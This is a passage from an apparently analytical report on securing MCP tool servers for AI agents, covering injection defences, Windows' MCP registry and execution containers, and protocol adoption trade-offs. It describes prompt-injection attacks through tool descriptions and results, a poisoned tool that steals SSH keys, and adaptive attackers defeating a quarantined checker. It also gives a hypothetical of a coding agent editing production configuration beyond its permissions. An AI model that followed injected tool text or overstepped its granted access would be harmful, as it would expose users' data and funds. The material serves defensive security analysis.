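The handles worked well. Attempts to remove or replace the shop's tools succeeded every time without them and never with them. For injections hidden in otherwise valid tools, Lee and colleagues added the defences in stages:

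| Defence | Attacks through descriptions (of 80) | Attacks through returned values (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Browser labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Removing text by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
| Quarantined model reads the text | 0 | 2 |

The part of the design closest to browser security made almost no difference to injection. Any script that registers a tool, even a malicious script, gets a genuine handle, and the labels don't distinguish between scripts on the same page. The improvement came from controlling the text that reached the privileged model. In the two remaining attacks, the agent called a malicious tool before the quarantined model had finished checking, because the tool's name suited the task.

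An attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and could see which attempts worked exploited this weakness. Of 16 description attacks, 15 succeeded, usually after one rewrite. The 0 out of 80 result therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt. Lee and colleagues suggest making the agent wait until every tool has been checked. The check would also have to cover names.

Their tests also show why removing a tool isn't enough. In one attack, a tool on the first page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer. Deleting the tool when the user moved to another page lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the conversation. Invalidating the tool's output as well lowered the rate to zero. An agent host therefore has to invalidate a page's tool output in the model's context when the user leaves the page, much as a browser can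 discard a page's memory when the page closes.

### Separating text before the model reads it

Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest giving each origin its own agent, which would restore some of the separation that browsers have. Iqbal's INTACT goes further and shows the model one page element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far. The model sees no text from other elements and can choose an action only for the current one. INTACT asks the user before acting on anything a third party created or changed.

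Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with a model told to obey any instruction it read. The attack influenced the plan on 73.1% of pages when the model read the whole page, compared with 12.8% under INTACT, where the harmful step would still need the user's approval. Only 10.1% of the steps in harmless tasks involved third-party elements, so about nine in ten steps would need no prompt.

The separation increased median planning time from 2.5 seconds to 83, although Iqbal estimates that running model calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5. Another model rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable for the task, twice the share for whole-page plans. The planner also can't compare elements, so it can't pick the cheapest of several products. A host that showed the model one server's results at a time would have the same difficulty with any task that combines results from several servers.

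### What browsers had that agent hosts lack

Browser security developed slowly. Netscape introduced an early same-origin policy in 1995, and Chrome turned on site isolation for most desktop users only in 2018. Even ordinary features, such as searching for a word within a page, had to be redesigned once a page's frames were in different processes. Agent hosts don't have to repeat all of this work, since they can use existing sandboxes and brokers.

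Browser makers also had unusual power to impose restrictions. Google, Apple and Mozilla make the engines inside nearly all browsers, so websites have to adapt when the three agree on a rule. Adoption was slower when they left a protection to individual sites, as Iqbal notes of content security policies. Agent hosts have not yet agreed on common rules. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found differences between agentic browsers in almost everything they tested. The largest AI companies could probably require a separate sandbox for each server in their own products, but a publisher who disliked the rule could still reach users through other hosts.

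The exceptions would be the hardest part to copy. Browser engineers designed a separate mechanism for each legitimate kind of exchange between sites, such as CORS for requests and a messaging function for embedded frames. In each case, programmers on both sides knew what data they wanted to exchange. Agents make such exchanges constantly, for purposes that users describe in ordinary language. A host with *n* servers has *n*(*n* − 1) possible directions of transfer (90 for ten servers). Allowing or blocking each direction entirely wouldn't be enough, because a user may want the agent to copy a meeting time from an email into a shared calendar, but not the rest of the email.

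## Windows as a case of compulsory requirements

The maker of an operating system has much the same power over local tool servers as browser makers have over websites. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that Windows 11 would have a registry of MCP servers, and that servers would have to meet security requirements to be listed.

### The plan of May 2025

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set five conditions for a listing:

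- The publisher signs the code, so Windows can check where it came from and block it later if necessary.
- The server can't change its tool definitions while it runs.
- The interfaces that the server exposes undergo security testing.
- The server has package identity, a name that Windows ties to an installed package.
- The server declares the privileges it needs.

Windows would also route all traffic between hosts and servers through a trusted proxy, isolate servers "where applicable", and have users approve each pairing of a host with a tool. Microsoft warned that the conditions could change during the preview.

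Several of these measures are weak unless combined. A declaration of privileges has no effect unless something enforces it, as isolation can. A signature ties the declaration to a publisher whom Microsoft can block.

### One server from package to tool call

A public preview followed in November 2025. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity* uses a sample server with three tools, which fetch a random fact, a random quotation and the weather in a city. The security company Origin reverse-engineered the preview to find out what happens inside Windows, and published the results in Origin's *ODR* (2026). Together they show how a call to the weather tool works:

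1. The developer builds the server as an `.exe` file and puts it in an MSIX package, the Windows format for installable apps. A file called `manifest.json` lists every tool with its description and argument schema. The developer signs the package, and a public release needs a certificate from an authority that Windows already trusts.
2. When the user installs the package, Windows adds the server to the on-device registry, a catalogue on the user's own computer. The registry replaces the command that would start the server with one that starts the proxy, `odr.exe`.
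3. A host reads the tool list from the registry without starting the server.
4. When the host tries to start the server, it starts the proxy instead. The proxy identifies the host from its process and certificate, then checks the manifest and any rules the administrator has set. If the user hasn't yet approved this host for this server, Windows asks.
5. The proxy runs under the user's account but starts the server under a separate agent account, in a separate Windows session. The server can't read the user's files or credentials, or see the windows the user has open.
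6. The host's `get_weather` request passes through the proxy, which logs it. The server fetches the forecast from the internet and replies the same way.

The sample doesn't need the user's files. A server that needs them must name in its package a folder such as Documents, Downloads or Pictures, and Windows asks the user for permission when a host uses the server.

The tool list in the manifest is a simple defence against definitions that change after approval. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, the list, including descriptions and schemas, must match what the server returns when it runs. If it doesn't, the server can no longer run in the default mode. This check would have stopped the switch in the WhatsApp case. A publisher can still change a description by releasing a new package, but the new text is then in a signed file that others can inspect.

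The format will need updating, however, because the manifest also has to contain the server's reply to `initialize`, the handshake that MCP's July 2026 release removed.

### How the preview differs from the plan

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced the preview and listed three criteria for servers in the registry: signed packaging with an identity, declared capabilities, and containment. The technical documentation adds a fourth, a fixed tool list.

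| May 2025 plan | Documented preview |
|---|---|
| Signed code | Required |
| Fixed tool definitions | Required, through the manifest |
| Security testing | Not among the criteria |
| Package identity | Required |
| Declared privileges | Required, but a file grant isn't limited to the server that asked |
| Isolation "where applicable" | Default for local servers |
| Approval for each host and tool | Approval for each host and server |

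Isolation became stricter, but approval now covers a whole server instead of each tool, so a server that can both search and delete files needs only one approval. Origin also found that the approval prompt takes the server's name from the manifest, where the publisher can write almost anything.

The loss of security testing matters more, because it was the only condition that involved examining what a server does. Microsoft had predicted that the five conditions would prevent attacks such as tool poisoning, but a publisher could package the poisoned adding tool that Invariant Labs demonstrated and meet every criterion in the preview. The tool's description would contain the malicious instructions from the first release, so it would never have to change. The server would declare no folders, because the model would read the SSH key with one of the host's own tools. Microsoft could revoke the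 publisher's certificate only after someone noticed the theft.

According to Microsoft, a contained server can also access the internet, so one with permission to read the Documents folder can upload all of it to any address. AgentBound's containers block every destination the user or developer hasn't named.

### Few existing servers qualify

A contained server has to be an `.exe` file with package identity. Many MCP servers are Python or JavaScript programs that users run from source, so their developers would have to build an executable, package it and obtain a certificate.

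Microsoft said in November 2025 that developers could package servers as either MSIX or MCP bundles, a standard format for distributing servers. Bundles would have been an easier route, but they can't run in the agent session, and Microsoft leaves directly installed ones out of the registry by default. Users can include them with a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors", which Microsoft intends for testing.

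The rules can even discourage packaging. In the preview, a packaged server always runs contained, so developers have to distribute a server unpackaged if it must work in the user's own session, perhaps to control an open program. Some of the servers that need the most power therefore end up outside the signed route.

### One file grant for every server

Windows departs furthest from least privilege in how it handles files. When a server requests access to a folder and the user agrees, Windows grants the permission to the host, and every MCP server the host uses can then read the folder.

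Suppose a chat program uses *n* servers, and *D*ᵢ is the set of folders the user approved at the request of server *i*. With permissions for each server, server *i* could reach only *D*ᵢ. On Windows, every one of them can reach

*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ.

If one of those servers handles invoices and requests access to the Documents folder, the user has good reason to agree. A stranger's weather server in the same chat program can then read the folder too, although it never requested access, and can send the files to its publisher. This theft doesn't involve the model, so it needs no prompt injection. An administrator who had reviewed the weather server's package would have found no request for file access.

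So a server's declaration determines which folders it can request access to, but not which it can read. A malicious publisher does best to declare nothing and wait for another server to request access. The wait may be short, since most of the popular servers that Bühler and colleagues studied needed to read files.

Granting access to the host rather than to each server reduces the number of prompts. Ten servers that all wanted the same five folders could otherwise produce fifty requests, and people tend to stop reading long before that. The agent account may be another reason for granting access this way, because Windows normally gives file permissions to accounts, and separate permissions for each server would probably require separate accounts. Separate accounts would be worth the trouble, because isolation from the user's files does little against a malicious server once any other server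 on the host has obtained access to them.

Until Microsoft changes this, users can limit the damage by keeping servers from unknown publishers out of any host that can access their files. The preview has a settings page for each agent where users can turn off individual servers and manage file permissions.

### Servers outside the registry

These conditions apply only to servers in the registry, and Origin points out that registration isn't compulsory. A host can start a server directly, as hosts did before the registry existed, and the server then has the user's full rights. Microsoft's own tutorial starts the sample server this way, using a testing tool that launches the `.exe` file without the proxy.

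An attacker who can't or won't meet the conditions can therefore publish ordinary installation instructions and hope that people follow them. The registry protects people whose host takes servers only from it, which is easiest to arrange in a company that controls its employees' software. Administrators can also turn off registered servers or set a minimum security level for them, but they need other controls to stop a host from launching an unregistered program.

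This gap also keeps Windows open, because a hobbyist can publish a server without buying a certificate or learning Microsoft's packaging tools, and users can still run it. If popular hosts stopped accepting unregistered servers, the requirements would become a real barrier, but they would also start to protect most users.

Microsoft's command-line tool can also add remote servers to the registry. The proxy can check permissions and log calls to them, but Windows can't confine them. In Origin's listing, the entry for a test remote server contained a name, a description and an address, but no fixed tool list. Administrators can block remote servers, but Windows allows them by default.

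### Microsoft's later containment work

Microsoft's more recent announcements concern a different system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published for Microsoft's Build conference in June, introduced MXC and didn't mention MCP. MXC is a software kit for running agents, or parts of them, under a written policy. The developer or an administrator lists the files and network destinations that a piece of code may use, and Windows enforces the list.

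An October 2026 post from Microsoft, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but not edit that configuration. If the agent decides that editing it is the quickest way to finish the job, the container should block the attempt, and the agent can't rewrite the policy to give itself permission.

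MXC could fix two weaknesses of the registry. Its policies can restrict network destinations, and they come from the developer who runs the code or from an administrator, not from the publisher of a tool. A host could restore least privilege for each tool server by putting it in its own container with its own list of files, but the developer has to choose to do that. A host that puts the whole agent and all its local servers in one container has the same problem as the registry's shared file grants.

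MXC offers several levels of isolation. Process isolation is fast and suits coding agents, and GitHub's Copilot CLI already uses it. Session isolation adds a separate account and keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs (lightweight virtual machines) for untrusted outside code, which includes most tool servers run by strangers, but in June these VMs were still only planned.

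| Component | Latest documented status |
|---|---|
| Windows registry, proxy and agent sessions for MCP servers | Public preview from November 2025; documentation still marked pre-release in June 2026 |
| MXC | Early preview in June 2026; generally available in October |
| Micro-VMs and Linux containers in MXC | Planned as of June 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on cloud PCs | Generally available in June 2026 |
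| Central management of MXC containers | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |

The June and October entries for MXC and cloud PCs come from Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) and the October post. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) also reports that companies were still waiting for the policies they needed to manage MXC through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling employees' devices.

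The company's marketing has moved in the same direction. In May 2026, Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* presented MCP and the registry as the basis for agents on Windows. By November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* was promoting MXC and didn't mention either, although the two pages come from different regional versions of the site. Microsoft may still be developing the registry, but the part of its work in general release makes security optional for developers and sets no conditions for publishing a tool server.

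## What stricter protocols cost in openness and adoption

Microsoft can set conditions for tool servers on Windows because it controls the operating system. MCP's maintainers can write a rule into the specification, but thousands of publishers and many host makers then decide whether to follow it. A defence's chances of adoption therefore depend on how many parties have to act and whether the first to act gains anything before the others follow.

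### Who has to change

| Mechanism | Who has to change | What breaks for existing servers | Does anyone gain by adopting it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tool definitions | Publishers and hosts, plus someone to vouch for keys | Nothing while signing is optional; every unsigned server once it is compulsory | Hardly, since a signature is useless until hosts check it |
| Stored hashes of approved definitions | Hosts | Updates cause a new prompt | Yes, the host |
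| Scanning | Registries or hosts | Honest servers that the scanner wrongly flags | Yes, whoever runs the scanner |
| Isolation | Hosts or the operating system | Local servers that need files or addresses nobody granted | Yes, for local servers |
| Information-flow control | Hosts, plus someone to label data | Few servers, but some tasks fail | Yes, the host |
| Labels supplied by servers | Publishers and hosts | Nothing | Hardly |
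| Object capabilities | Hosts, users (who pick files instead of typing names) and eventually tool authors | Servers that open files by path, unless the host puts them in a container | Partly |
| Narrow tokens | The services that check them | Services that expect ordinary OAuth tokens, unless a gateway translates | Yes, a company with its own gateway |

A host maker could adopt several of these measures immediately without anyone else's agreement, but doing so would put it at a competitive disadvantage. If a server works in one host and fails in a stricter one, users will probably blame the stricter host.

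### How much existing defences cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the layer where someone could first block them: the model provider, the host, its client software, the server, the network or the registry. It also gives each attack a fallback layer. For a server that turns hostile after approval, the first layer is the registry and the fallback is the host.

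They then compared 13 defences with the list. Most work near the tools, scanning their descriptions or watching calls to them, and no defence covers more than 38% of the attacks that the host should stop first. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, which isn't always where someone has the authority to stop an attack. Judging by the table above, one reason may be that a security company can sell a scanner without persuading publishers or host makers to change anything.

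The percentages are unreliable, partly because the paper counts an attack as covered if a defence's position would reasonably let it detect, block or limit the attack, whether or not anyone has tested it. The paper is also inconsistent about which products cover which attacks. According to its text, only one product covers any network attacks, but its summary table lists three. The table also lists ToolHive as covering all the registry attacks, but the detailed list marks one of them, deceptive promotional descriptions, as not covered by any defence.

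In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) compared 12 defences with 23 kinds of attack and found that no single defence covered more than 34% of them. Their own design, MCPShield, combines capabilities, signed tool records, information-flow tracking and runtime rules, and they report that it covers 21 of the 23 (91%).

Several of the 12 aren't defences in the ordinary sense. MCPSecBench, which scores 34%, is a benchmark for measuring attacks. Its tests found that existing protections worked less than 30% of the time on average. A set of general "zero trust" principles scores 30%, the same as MCP-Guard, a working filter. Every attack also counts equally, however common or harmful it is. MCPShield's 91% describes a plan that nobody has built, as Acharya and Gupta acknowledge. The counts support the conclusion that no single mechanism is enough, but a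 buyer can't use them to predict how many attacks a product will stop.

### Additions that old software ignores

Designers can add protections that existing software ignores. These don't break that software, so publishers and hosts can adopt them at their own pace. MCPS, for example, wraps each message in a signed envelope and leaves the core protocol unchanged (Sharif). Similarly, MCP's official extensions are always opt-in, and both host and server have to support them (Model Context Protocol).

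An attacker can leave off a protection that hosts don't require. Suppose a mail server's publisher signs its tool definitions. An attacker can remove the signature from a poisoned copy, which then looks like any other unsigned server. A host that still accepts unsigned servers has no reason to refuse it.

How suspicious should a missing signature make the host? If a share *s* of honest servers sign and attackers never do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a server is malicious by

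1 / (1 − *s*).

The factor is only 1.03 at 3%, roughly the share of servers with a signed build record in MCP Observatory's index, which is too small to be useful. At 95%, it is 20. Optional signing therefore starts to help against unknown publishers only when nearly all honest publishers sign, and even then malicious publishers can sign too.

A compulsory signing rule works immediately, because the host refuses anything unsigned. But a host that imposed one now would lose most of its servers, so every host has a reason to wait for the others. The rule also gives power to whoever controls the trust root, since a publisher they won't certify can't reach users.

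Hosts can move gradually from accepting unsigned definitions to requiring signed ones. A website can make a browser refuse unencrypted connections to it for a set period, so an attacker can't remove the encryption on a later visit. A host could similarly record that a server has signed its definitions and reject unsigned ones from it afterwards. This excludes nobody and rewards publishers who sign early, though it doesn't protect the first connection.

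MCP's maintainers are using another method, a warning period, for a field called `iss` in login responses. A host that deals with many login services can be tricked into sending one service's login code to another. The `iss` field names the service that issued the response, which lets the host detect a mismatch. Under the July 2026 release, login services SHOULD include the field and hosts MUST check it when it is present (Model Context Protocol). If an honest service leaves it out, the host gets no protection. A future version will expect hosts to reject responses without the field, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes the check as already mandatory, but the July release requires it only when the field is present.

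### What MCP adopted in July 2026

The July release is the best evidence of what the project will make compulsory. Its largest change was a stateless core, in which each request carries everything a server needs to process it, so companies that run a server on many machines no longer have to send each user back to the same machine. The release also tightened authorization, set up a formal process for extensions, and guaranteed that deprecated features will remain for at least twelve months before they are removed.

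The compulsory security rules are mostly about authorization. For example, hosts must not reuse login credentials with a different authorization server, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires implementers to follow the security advice for OAuth 2.1. These rules apply familiar ideas more carefully. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements and finds that none introduces a fundamentally new authorization concept.

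Wiz's *Research Briefing* observed in April 2025 that MCP had no pinning, signing or package locking. The July 2026 changelog still doesn't require publishers to sign tool definitions, hosts to isolate servers or results to carry flow labels. The closest it comes to an isolation rule is for MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server supply a small web page, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. This sandbox doesn't cover the server itself. The release also deprecated Roots, which lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. Roots was only advisory, so deprecating it removes little protection.

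McCaffrey, a core maintainer who works at Microsoft, gives two main reasons for the release's priorities. Large deployments needed ordinary, scalable web infrastructure, and companies needed to know that "what they build today won't break tomorrow". Neither reason is an argument against signing or isolation, and the maintainers don't discuss making either compulsory for tool servers in their announcements.

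Adoption of the new MCP version was fast. The four main software kits supported it on release day (Model Context Protocol (2026)), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a rollout across its products. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports support from infrastructure companies and tool vendors within days. The stateless design saves money and trouble for a company that runs a busy server, and signing can't offer those savings. Usage figures are weaker evidence of adoption. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, but this doesn't show how many calls used the new version.

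In this release, MCP's maintainers broke existing software for the sake of scaling, which weakens the common argument that security has to be voluntary because an open protocol can't break existing software. They said that they don't intend to make a habit of it, and that new features should normally start as opt-in extensions. A proposal on the standards track now needs a matching test in the project's conformance suite before it becomes final. Such a test could easily check a signature, but it would be harder to test whether a host runs a local server in a container, because the messages between host and server look the same either way.

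Any compulsory rule would also take time to come into effect. If the maintainers deprecated unsigned tool definitions in the release due on 30 March 2027, Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* would normally allow their removal no earlier than the end of March 2028, and software development kits could support them for longer. The core maintainers can shorten the wait to ninety days for an active security risk that has no other remedy. Unsigned definitions probably wouldn't qualify, because a host can already store hashes of the definitions and use them to detect changes.

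### Duties passed to developers

Critics complain that the release moved security work from the protocol to the people who build on it. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, point to the identifiers that replace sessions. A shop's server might create a `basket_id`, which the model sends back with later requests. If the identifier is easy to guess and the server doesn't check who owns the basket, an attacker can take it over. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that an attacker could use prompt injection to read an identifier from the conversation or plant one in it.

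Zavodchik and colleagues, whose employer Akamai sells protection for such systems, are right that each developer now has to get this check correct. But an identifier works as a credential only if the server accepts it from anyone, and a server that also checks the caller's login can reject a stolen one. They also credit the release with removing protocol sessions, which attackers could steal, and with stopping servers from sending users unsolicited prompts. MCP never enforced consent or isolation, so the release did not shift that responsibility to developers.

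### How well servers followed earlier rules

Adding a rule to a protocol doesn't make servers follow it. MCP launched without authorization rules, and every later revision has added or tightened some (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Authorization is still optional, however, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers let anyone use their tools. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

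Servers that did use OAuth often implemented it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, there was a flaw in dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register itself automatically. The July release deprecates this method. The researchers could test only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls, so better-protected servers are probably under-represented.

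Padilla found even lower use of OAuth, with 380 of 414 servers lacking it. Across a larger group of 640 servers, 687 tools advertised that they could run shell commands without any login.

Hosting platforms can get more servers to require a login by making that decision for their customers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers in June 2025 and reached 76. Smithery, a commercial platform, hosted 56 of these, and 53 of the 56 required a login, compared with 10 of the other 20. Publishers who choose Smithery may care more about security, but the simplest explanation is that Smithery adds a login to every server it hosts.

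Sohail's scanner could list the tools of only seven servers, because login requirements blocked independent researchers as well as strangers. A platform that requires logins therefore makes it harder for outsiders to check its servers for poisoned tool definitions, unless it gives them access or publishes the definitions separately.

### Precedents from the web and package registries

Web encryption is the most encouraging precedent. Most sites once had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. In December 2015, when browsers loaded about 40% of pages over encrypted connections, the non-profit Let's Encrypt opened a service that issued certificates free and automatically. By its figures, the share reached 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Pressure from browsers also contributed, as when Chrome began marking all unencrypted pages "Not secure" in July 2018, but browser makers increased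 that pressure after compliance had become cheap. Let's Encrypt excludes hardly anyone, because it checks only that an applicant controls a domain.

Optional signatures did far worse on PyPI, the Python catalogue. In *Removing PGP from PyPI* (2023), PyPI administrator Donald Stufft reported that only 0.3% of files over three years were signed, and that users could meaningfully verify just 36% of the 1,069 keys used. PyPI stopped accepting the signatures. In November 2024 it introduced signed build records, and about 17% of uploads in 2025 included one. Much of the improvement came from automation, because the standard publishing tool creates the record without the developer having to manage a key.

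When each site has to write its own security rules, the rules can fail on almost every site, as happened with content security policy. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) studied the policies of about 1.7 million hosts and found that 99.34% of those hosts got no protection against injected scripts. Many policies allowed scripts from large, popular domains, and 14 of the 15 most commonly allowed domains contained something an attacker could use to bypass the policy. Lists of permitted destinations for tool servers have the same weakness.

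### The case for openness

Small publishers have the most to lose from compulsory rules. A hobbyist whose server has twenty users won't pay for an audit, and may give up if publishing requires a certificate and a new packaging format. Experimental servers change many times a day, so any step that needs outside approval would slow the work that made MCP useful. Many companies also run private servers that they don't want to list in a public registry.

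A company that controls the trust root could also refuse a competitor's tool or remove a tool under government pressure. The companies that already make the popular hosts are the most able to run a trust root. Siddique proposes an open format for evidence, with commercial authorities to vouch for the evidence, but concedes that these authorities would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

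Hosting may already be concentrated. Of Sohail's 76 servers, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. That figure partly reflects the sample, since 150 of the 179 servers Sohail tried came from Smithery's catalogue. Still, a platform's default settings can determine what thousands of publishers do without any change to the protocol.

Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, sees more promise in platforms, because their registries, allowlists and policy checks can turn a standard's advice into protection. Both views can be right. A company's security team has good reason to restrict which tools employees use, and employees who disagree can complain to someone. But an independent publisher rejected by every major host has no comparable remedy.

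One reply is to have several trust roots, which lets a company sign its own private servers. But if a host accepts a public server that any one root has signed, a single careless or compromised authority can let an attacker in. This happened to the web in 2011, when an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google, and browsers accepted them.

A host could instead require signatures from any two of five roots. If each root independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, an attacker's chance of being able to satisfy the host is about 4.9% when one signature is enough and about 0.1% when two are required. A publisher could still qualify unless four of the five roots refused to sign. However, honest publishers would have to satisfy two roots, and these probabilities don't hold if the roots share software, owners or a government.

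Another reply is graduated trust, as in MCPS's levels. It is most useful when the level determines what a server can reach. A host could run an unsigned local server in a container with no private files or network access, and allow more as evidence about the server accumulates. The hobbyist could then publish without anyone's permission, and users could try the server at little risk. But a calendar or mail tool is useless without private data, so its publisher would need certification or a user willing to override the default. Many users will override it if hosts make that easy, judging by how readily they approve other prompts. If hosts make it hard, publishers of such tools will again need a gatekeeper's approval.
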